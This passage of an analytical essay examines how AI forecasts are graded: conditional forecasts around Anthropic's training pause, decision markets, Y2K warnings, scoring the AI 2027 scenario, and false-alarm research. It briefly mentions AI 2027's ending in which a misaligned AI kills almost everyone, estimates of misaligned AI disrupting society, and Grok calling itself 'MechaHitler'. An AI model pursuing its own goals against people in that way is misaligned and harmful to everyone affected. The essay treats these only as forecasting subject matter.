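The new forecasts also cover a narrower question than most readers are asking. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if development continues at full speed, and a 10% chance if there is a serious slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the overall probability that the milestone arrives by then is also 40%. One reader wanted the group's updates paired with similar ones about policy and the companies' decisions, which would help readers estimate the chance of a slowdown.

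Taken literally, the condition was already false when the group adopted it. Sam Altman had said that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the pause lasted two weeks. If any pause breaks the condition, every forecast the group has made since August is void, and no result could count against the group.

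In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three days later, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gave a date for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". The group evidently meant a looser condition than Jurkovic's. A modest slowdown, even by one cautious company, would void Jurkovic's forecast but not the group's.

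### Grading through Anthropic's delay

A test case came within weeks, when Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company was not reacting to a specific incident. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay could get longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

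The six-week pretraining pause was certainly deliberate, but it is less clear whether it was substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

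Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was comparing six weeks with the gap between rivals, while Lifland was asking how much later the technology would arrive. Only Lifland's question matters for grading a date. Even if his group had been certain that the milestone would come in 2027, with every day equally likely, the chance of it falling in any particular three-day period would be less than 1%. A three-day delay is therefore no reason to void the forecast, though a very careful grader could move the deadline from December 31, 2027 to January 3, 2028.

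Other measures could matter more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer wait would delay it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days.

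Those figures come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they aren't independent support for Lifland's. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, it will probably be wrong about the delays too, and a grader who relied on it would be using the forecasters' model to excuse the forecasters' misses. A rule written beforehand could limit this problem:

> If companies or governments deliberately slow AI development, the deadline moves later by the median delay that independent groups estimate within 60 days of the slowdown's announcement. At least one of these groups must not use the forecaster's model. If the total delay exceeds six months, the forecast is void.

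The six-month limit is arbitrary, but everyone would know it in advance.

The group is in a similar position to the minister's adviser. It publishes short timelines and urges companies to pause because of them. If the companies pause, its forecasts may never be scored. That isn't evidence that the group exaggerates, and its December estimate works against its own interest. The group said that Anthropic's delay sets the milestone back by two or three days, so it can hardly blame that delay if the milestone doesn't come in 2027.

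### "If A, then B" and "A causes B"

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead people who use it to choose a policy. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The right answer could be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 could help them win and then continue into 2027. Similarly, AI might progress more slowly in futures with new regulation because a serious accident caused both the regulation and the slowdown.

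Economists and computer scientists have run into this problem with decision markets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, plus a rule for choosing an action based on their prices. The obvious rule, picking the action that looks best, doesn't always reward traders for honesty.

Suppose an agency will adopt one of two safety rules. Market prices imply a 50% chance that rule A works and a 78% chance that rule B does, while a trader believes the true figures are 75% and 80%. Each trader is paid according to how much they improve the Brier score. If this trader reports honestly, the agency picks B, and the trader can expect 0.0004 for moving B from 78% to 80%. But if the trader raised A to 75% and pushed B down to 70%, the agency would pick A, the worse rule, and the trader could expect 0.0625. The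 trader loses nothing by lying about B, because the agency voids the market on the rule it doesn't adopt.

The known solution is to choose partly at random. Every action gets some chance of selection, and the agency divides the payment for a forecast about the chosen action by the chance that action had of being chosen. Forecasters then no longer gain by lying about B. Random choice also deals with Alexander's problem, because an accident or a bad economy can't influence it. However, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must sometimes pick an action that looks worse. It is hard to imagine a government doing this with AI regulation.

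AI forecasters may offer another way to score conditional claims. Alexander describes splitting a forecast by many background facts, such as whether the economy was already weak, and then changing only the fact the claim is about. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a person about but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has shown how well it works. The method also depends on including the right facts, and a grader would have trouble noticing a missing one because nobody can rerun the 2026 election with the other result.

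The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build empires, to test whether AI can tell conditional and causal questions apart. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains the basic set-up. AI players start a game, the researchers freeze it at some turn and describe the position in words, and a model forecasts what comes later, such as whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60. The researchers can then replay the game many times from the frozen position to find out how often the event happens. A condition that isn't met in one run can still be tested in another, and the researchers can change a single thing in a saved game to see what it causes.

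The early results are poor. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) compared conditional forecasts by 24 models with the true conditional probabilities from replays. The average squared gap was about 0.12, equivalent to being off by roughly 34 percentage points. No model did better than always guessing 50% on a separate set of 50 ordinary questions about events whose true probability averaged 98%. The way the researchers grouped the questions in their prompts may explain part of this.

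These conditional scores measure how well a model predicts B when A holds, which doesn't show whether it can predict the effect of changing A. Success in a game also might not carry over to politics. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which uses Freeciv for a similar test, warns that good results do "not validate policy recommendations for human societies".

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People usually give warnings hoping that someone will act on them. If the harm doesn't come, the person who gave the warning will say the action worked, and critics will say there was never any danger. The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900, so people feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States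 alone, and very little went wrong when the date came.

There is good evidence that the repairs prevented failures. Programs broke when programmers set clocks forward in tests, and some unrepaired systems later caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

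The evidence that Y2K repairs prevented a general collapse is much weaker. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less, yet they also had few serious problems. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers, but it is still a reason to doubt the most dramatic warnings. By late 1999 many governments were fairly confident there would be no disaster, because so much of the work was done.

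A quiet New Year couldn't have settled the argument. Suppose a warner had given serious disruption a 60% chance without repairs and 5% with them, while a sceptic said 1% either way. Once the repairs are made, the 60% forecast can't be scored, so the warner gets no credit for it, even though it was the claim that mattered most. With repairs, the warner gave calm a 95% chance and the sceptic gave it 99%, so a calm outcome favours the sceptic by only 1.04 to 1.

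To earn that credit, a warner has to record the probability of harm with and without action, what counts as enough action and by when, and how likely people are to take it. Most importantly, they should name a place where people probably won't act and predict what will go wrong there. In 1998, someone warning about the Y2K bug could have listed 100 computers whose owners planned no repairs and predicted that 40 would fail. If a sceptic had predicted two failures, both could have learned a lot from the result, unless the owners had skipped repairs because they knew their machines were safe.

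Warnings about AI seldom include any of this. Amodei writes that the risks depend on people's choices and can be "very small" if people choose well, but he gives no probability for either case. If the next few years go well, he can credit the safeguards, and his critics can say that his worries were unfounded. Nobody can compare a world with safeguards to one without them to see whether they prevented an extinction, but claims about smaller harms are easier to test. Before testing a particular safeguard, a company could publish its predictions of how often its models will break into other computers during the tests, with and without it.

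## Grading a scenario: AI 2027

A forecast about office work that assumes no new regulation has one condition, but a detailed scenario has dozens because each event assumes the ones before it. AI 2027, the best-known AI scenario, was published in April 2025 and describes the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month. Its authors have graded it in public more than once, and the result depends heavily on how they combine the scores for its parts.

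### Why the whole story is almost certainly false

The chance that everything in AI 2027 happens as written is close to zero. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, supposed that the story needs eight independent developments and gave each what he considered a generous 5% chance, which makes the chance of all eight about 4 in 100 billion. He thinks the story persuades people because it is vivid, and compares it to an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most of their volunteers thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

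A tiny chance for the story doesn't mean a tiny chance of disaster, though. The eight developments aren't independent, since AI that can automate programming would make most of the later ones more likely. The 5% is also a guess, and at 80% each the chance of all eight would be 17%. Many other stories could also end in disaster. AI 2027 had to give its fictional AI a specific goal, for example, which Lifland told AXRP he thought perhaps 10% or 20% likely, but an AI with a different harmful goal could be just as dangerous.

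Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a realistic story either. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any month leaves it out, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. He suspects that AI 2027 contains too few such events.

Kokotajlo defends scenarios as a complement to narrow forecasts. Writing out every step can show that an idea that sounded crazy is plausible, or that a plausible one has plot holes nobody can fix. Readers can then check the parts one at a time. However, if everything happens in the right order but a little late, a strict grader will mark every date wrong. The grading of AI 2027 therefore also measures how fast reality is moving compared with the story.

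### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It told a year-by-year story, and he "fully" expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found it "frighteningly accurate". The table shows some of the predictions they discussed.

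| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training a model costs over $100 million in 2023, and AI revenue covers it | Both happened |
| The US and China fight over chips in 2024 | The US restricted exports in 2022, so the date was too late |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy well in 2025 | An AI did so in 2022, so the date was too late |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political camps by 2026 | Much less than he expected |
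| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Billions, by Kokotajlo's count |
| AI assistants become widely useful in 2026 | Yes |

He was also right that companies would improve AI by letting models work for longer before answering and by combining several models that check each other's work. He expected companies to develop AI agents by training language models on games, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

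This record is impressive, but it doesn't amount to a score. Kokotajlo admits that his predictions about chip factories weren't precise enough to grade properly, and that he was lucky with some of the exact years. People also read the essay today partly because it did well, while few look for scenarios from 2021 that did badly. In the essay, he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed but more accurate story of their own from 2021. That is a fair way to compare forecasters, but a prediction can still be wrong even if no critic made a better one.

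Collier asked how much this should raise her trust in AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The newer scenario covers fewer years but includes more changes in the technology, the largest of which has no precedent.

### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they help the company improve its algorithms 50% faster. AI automates programming in early 2027, then research, and by the end of the year it beats people at everything. China steals one of the models, which makes both countries less willing to slow down. In one ending the race continues, and in 2030 an AI with its own goals kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe.

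AI 2027 was written one period at a time, scrapped, and rewritten. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in a straight line. AI 2027 is much less certain about 2027, when AI starts to speed up its own development in the scenario, and says this part could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. Someone who expected steady progress through 2026 and no rapid acceleration afterwards would therefore have made many of the same predictions for the period so far.

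### The pace multiplier

To grade a numerical prediction, the authors estimate a pace. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Growth that took a little over two months in the scenario took about six months in reality, so the pace was roughly 0.4.

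The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) covers 15 of the scenario's predictions for 2025. The group sorted them into categories, calculated the pace of progress in each, and averaged the results. Progress came out at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the type of average, and the group reported it as roughly 65%.

OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in AI 2027. Averaged together, revenue and valuation moved at about 80% of the predicted pace, but neither was close to 80% on its own. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.

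The length of the programming tasks that AI can complete was growing either slightly faster or much more slowly than predicted, depending on which version of the prediction the authors graded. The pace was 1.04 times that of a typical run of their original model that matched the scenario. But the graph they had shared with the public contained an error, and the pace was only 0.66 times the one shown there.

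The worst result was 17%, for "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up a company's work on better algorithms. Most of the shortfall arose because the authors had revised their estimate of uplift at the start of the story. In an invented example, the story has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, while in reality it rises from 1.0 to 1.25. The actual gain of 0.25 is almost as large as the predicted 0.3, but uplift has only reached the level that the story reached after two months, so the pace is 17%. That score correctly shows that the company is behind, but it understates how fast uplift is growing.

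### How the average changes the date

Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred 65% because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power, so they didn't want those seven to dominate the result. This is a good reason, and choosing the lower figure made their record look worse.

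The last step is to stretch the rest of the story by the same factor. In the story, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication. The table repeats this calculation for other averages, including the top of a range the authors gave in August.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Jump begins | Superintelligence |
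|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Authors' preferred figure, February | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions, February | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The same February evidence therefore gives dates for superintelligence about a year and a half apart. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

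### The August revision

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put reality at about 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Some of the change came from events, such as revenue moving further ahead of the story, but the list of predictions had also changed. Lifland and colleagues dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They didn't grade the Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data, and they now estimated uplift separately for public and internal models.

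Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it is a bad way to judge how well the authors predicted the future, because their misses from 2025 should still count. The rise from 65% to 70–90% therefore partly reflects developments in AI and partly reflects a change in what is being measured.

The authors named public attention to AI as their biggest error. They had chosen a survey to measure it, and the survey showed no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They are probably right about AI's prominence, but they were also right to leave the error in the results, because they chose the survey.

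Uplift was still far behind the other measures. In the story, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and merges its companies' efforts, but the authors saw no sign of this. They also judged that American companies hadn't reached the level of security in the story. Their prediction about China's technical position was more accurate. The best Chinese company is about six months behind in the story, and one index of AI capabilities suggested a gap of four months, which the authors thought might be too low.

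### Median dates that moved later, then earlier

The authors' actual forecasts always differed from the story. The table shows their median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

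| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in the group's model and after a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. In April 2026, he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, newer models were completing longer programming tasks sooner than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought AI would need to handle three-year tasks before it could replace a company's programmers. After seeing what Anthropic's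 Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered this to one year.

By August, Kokotajlo's median for when AI would replace the programmers was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. They now had three ways to estimate the date, based on task length, revenue and uplift. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the settings for all three himself, although he tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

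The largest change came in November, after METR studied Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. METR's report was the main reason they forecast that AI would be able to replace human researchers in 2027.

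Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If METR's central estimate is right, the earlier forecasts look much too slow. But at the bottom of METR's range, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. The story reaches roughly that speedup in early 2026, so reality would be well behind it. The claim of a five-month lead depends on one estimate at one company, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

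### The newspapers and the title

In early 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo was backing down. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc. wrote that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although even the scenario's darker ending puts this in 2030.

Some of the reports compared Kokotajlo's old modal year with a new median. They also mistook the date displayed on the group's website for his view, when it came from Lifland's settings. Lifland expected everything later, so this mistake made the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast look larger. The website did explain whose settings they were, and the group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

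The newspapers had the direction right, though. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later. They can't be blamed for not foreseeing that he would reverse more than half of that shift by April.

The title made the confusion much more likely. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 two months before publication. Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he explained that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland has also said that moving the story by a year would have been a lot of work. Other members of the team expected the events later still, and Alexander suggested reading the story as faster than about 80% of the possible futures. This was public from the first day, but most people who hear the title never read the blog post.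 The group added a clarification to the scenario's website only in November 2025.

A story written one likely step at a time also may not end in the most likely year. Suppose five steps must happen in order, and each has the same small chance every day, with an average wait of a year. The most likely day for each step is the first possible one, so the story would fit all five into a week. But the most likely date for the fifth step is about four years away. The authors checked their overall dates separately and say that most of them had 2027 or 2028 as their most likely year, so the effect on AI 2027 was probably much smaller.

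### titotal's criticism of the model

The most detailed criticism of the timeline model came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. He mainly objected to the assumption that the length of tasks AI can do might grow "superexponentially", meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, at which point the task length becomes infinite. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, this happens after ten years, so a small change in a number that nobody can measure well moves the predicted date by years.

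titotal argued that this assumption had no empirical support and that very different curves fitted the few existing measurements about equally well. The critique also showed that the graph the authors had shared didn't represent what their model usually predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and promised to correct the graph, but they didn't accept the main conclusion. They replied that they would have liked more data too, but that any forecast of this kind must include important things nobody has measured. They considered their model the least bad one available and challenged others to build a better one. By then they had a revised version, whose median dates for AI that could replace the best programmers were 2029 and 2030. It still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of that happening by the end of 2027. They thought the chance was lower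 without the superexponential assumption, but still above 10%.

titotal was right that the model deserved much less confidence than its graphs suggested. "Least bad" is a weak defence, because the best available model can still be too poor to rely on. But a model's faults don't show which way its dates are wrong. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that his own 2030 date for superhuman programming looked better than the original model's December 2028. Three months later, he expected AI to replace the researchers as well in 2027.

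### Authors as graders

The authors chose the predictions, estimated many of the results and decided how to average them. Their comments on the rest of the story are even looser. They wrote that its account of unreliable but useful agents "seems broadly accurate", which is fair but hard to disprove. They also admitted that the passage on how companies write rules for their models was an easy prediction, because it was already true at publication.

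The authors did report misses that made them look worse. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, but they judged the real gap between leading American companies to be two months at most. A reader objected that they hadn't said which company was ahead. In the story, public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 also stop, unless users provoke them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked some of its behaviour, so the authors left open whether the incident counted as a miss.

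An outside grader scored the scenario more favorably than its authors did. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the story predicted would happen by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and called this a delay of about one month. About four months of the story had taken five, so the pace was roughly 80%. At that pace, the events of January 2027 would come about five months late. The authors' own estimate of the pace was lower, at 65%, which is some evidence that they weren't flattering themselves, although the outsider graded only the first few months and considered those predictions the easiest to check.

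## Whether false alarms discredit later warnings

The crying-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to later warnings because earlier ones were false alarms. Some people who worry about AI fear losing their audience this way, and some of their critics think they already deserve to lose it.

In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had helped review famous AI predictions in 2014, described how warnings about AI could lose credibility. Hundreds of scientists and executives had recently signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but he thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. In that case, he wrote, people in 2028 would have seen the benefits of AI and some everyday harms but no catastrophe, and "that whole 2023 furore is starting to look a bit silly". Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed. The world might then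 be entering its most dangerous period with leaders who were harder to persuade.

The argument depends on four claims:

- People hear warnings about AI as deadlines.
- The deadlines pass without a disaster.
- People then distrust everyone who gives such warnings, including those who named no date.
- The distrust lasts until the danger is real.

The argument fails if any one of them is false.

### Do people hear deadlines?

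Some critics attribute deadlines to forecasters who never set them. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, complains that the industry has spent five years calling unimaginable risks imminent. Jones links to a news report on the 2023 extinction statement, but that statement gave no date. Other critics accused Geoffrey Hinton of crying wolf soon after his 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI, which can't be proved wrong until 2043. Newspapers also reported AI 2027's most likely year as a firm prediction.

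The general public may hear a vaguer warning than a dated prediction. Pollsters usually ask whether people worry about AI, so their results don't show how many have a particular year in mind.

### Have the deadlines passed?

Very few dated warnings of an AI catastrophe have reached their dates. Yudkowsky's dates for a nanotechnological war passed, but hardly anyone outside the AI risk communities had heard of them. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, gives less weight to people who work in AI partly because most of their predictions have been wrong. Jones cites failed predictions from the wider technology industry, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's promise, about fifteen years ago, to put a man on Mars within ten years. These failures are good reasons to doubt the industry's dates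 for its own products, but they are little evidence of whether the products are dangerous. Since 2022, forecasts have more often put advances in AI capabilities too late than too early.

More warnings will soon reach their predicted dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted AI able to replace human researchers in 2027. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Shlegeris saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. If nothing like that happens by November 2027, the outcome will be the one he thought more likely, at about 80%, but many people will remember his warning as a false alarm.

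### Do people distrust everyone who warns?

Public concern about AI has risen overall since 2023, though not among conservatives. It would probably have fallen if false alarms had discredited the people who warn about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

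Other polls that month also found widespread worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes a poll that put the first figure at 63%, but the questions differed, so the gap means little. A Politico poll came closer to measuring trust. Most Americans in it accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

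These polls are still imperfect evidence. They came out in the weeks after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the risk of extinction, and the news may have temporarily raised the numbers. Worry can also be widespread without being strong. In 2025, fewer than 1% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

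Politics seems to explain the lack of change among conservatives better than a crying-wolf effect does, because liberals also heard three more years of warnings without seeing a catastrophe, and they became much more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

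Writers who do distrust the warnings mainly object to the motives behind them. Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning that companies advertise the power of their products by exaggerating the danger. Ball thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why protesters against data centres have so little to do with activists worried about extinction, the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products look powerful and distracts from everyday harms. An excellent forecasting record wouldn't answer this complaint, because a company with something to sell could also predict accurately.

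A few critics distrust warnings about technology in general. In December 2024 the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors did fear that railway travel drove some passengers mad, but that is a much smaller harm than extinction.

### Does the distrust last?

When Ó hÉigeartaigh published his argument, one reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so people would sense that more was coming and wouldn't see the 2023 warnings as crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader expected people to enjoy useful AI that had caused no large-scale harm, and to blame the "doomers" for slowing down something wonderful.

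The first reader looks right so far, because AI has become far more impressive and worry has grown with it. But this doesn't settle the argument, since Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing what would happen if dangerous AI took more than ten years to arrive. His forecast will be void if such AI arrives before 2033, and otherwise the period he was worried about has barely started.

Warnings about war give a longer record. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls a British prime minister predicting after the First World War that the next one would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. These warnings were badly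 overconfident, and Mueller uses them to cast doubt on the ones about AI. They are also evidence against the crying-wolf argument, because "cosmic alarmism" wouldn't have survived if failed warnings caused lasting distrust.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The best evidence on false alarms comes from warnings about other dangers, especially the weather. In some of the first experiments, described in a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. The second threat produced weaker physical signs of fear. But people can be less frightened by a warning and still act on it, so researchers needed to study behaviour.

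In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compares areas with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and holding other factors constant. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths, but it is indirect because Simmons and Sutter had no data on who took shelter. Areas with many false alarms could also differ in ways they didn't measure.

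For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Each ten-percentage-point rise in a county's false-alarm rate was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, which would reduce an 80% response rate to about 77%. The same rise was associated with about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

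However, the residents didn't seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, about 65% said 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. After controlling for other factors, their ratings didn't match the real rate or predict how they responded to warnings. People may learn to ignore warnings without keeping track of how many are false. Some other difference between the counties could also explain the result, and only 11% of the households sampled gave an interview. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

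A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action.

Research on hurricanes has generally found that false alarms have little or no effect on whether people heed later warnings. In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied evacuation decisions afterward and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people would leave the next time. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) infers from their work that people objected less to false alarms than to official orders they believed ignored their personal situations. He also cites a review of hurricane studies which found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily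 would evacuate again.

Hurricane evacuees can usually see why the warning was reasonable, because they can see on television that the storm changed course. This may partly explain the difference from tornadoes. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, concludes that one false alarm usually doesn't reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened. Repeated false alarms are more damaging, and warnings about hazards with a high false alarm rate become less effective at getting people to act early.

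### Salting the roads

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they could pay $1,000 of pretend money to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

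LeClerc's dissertation gives results for 354 students. Most received advice from a computer, which told different groups to salt roads at different probabilities of freezing, and some also saw the probability itself. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

| Computer advised salting at | Share of advice that was a false alarm | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
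|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% or more | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% or more | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% or more | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust rose slightly as false alarms became rarer. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no statistically significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality. Showing the probability improved decisions and made students more likely to follow the advice. It also increased trust, though the gain was only marginally significant at the 20% threshold.

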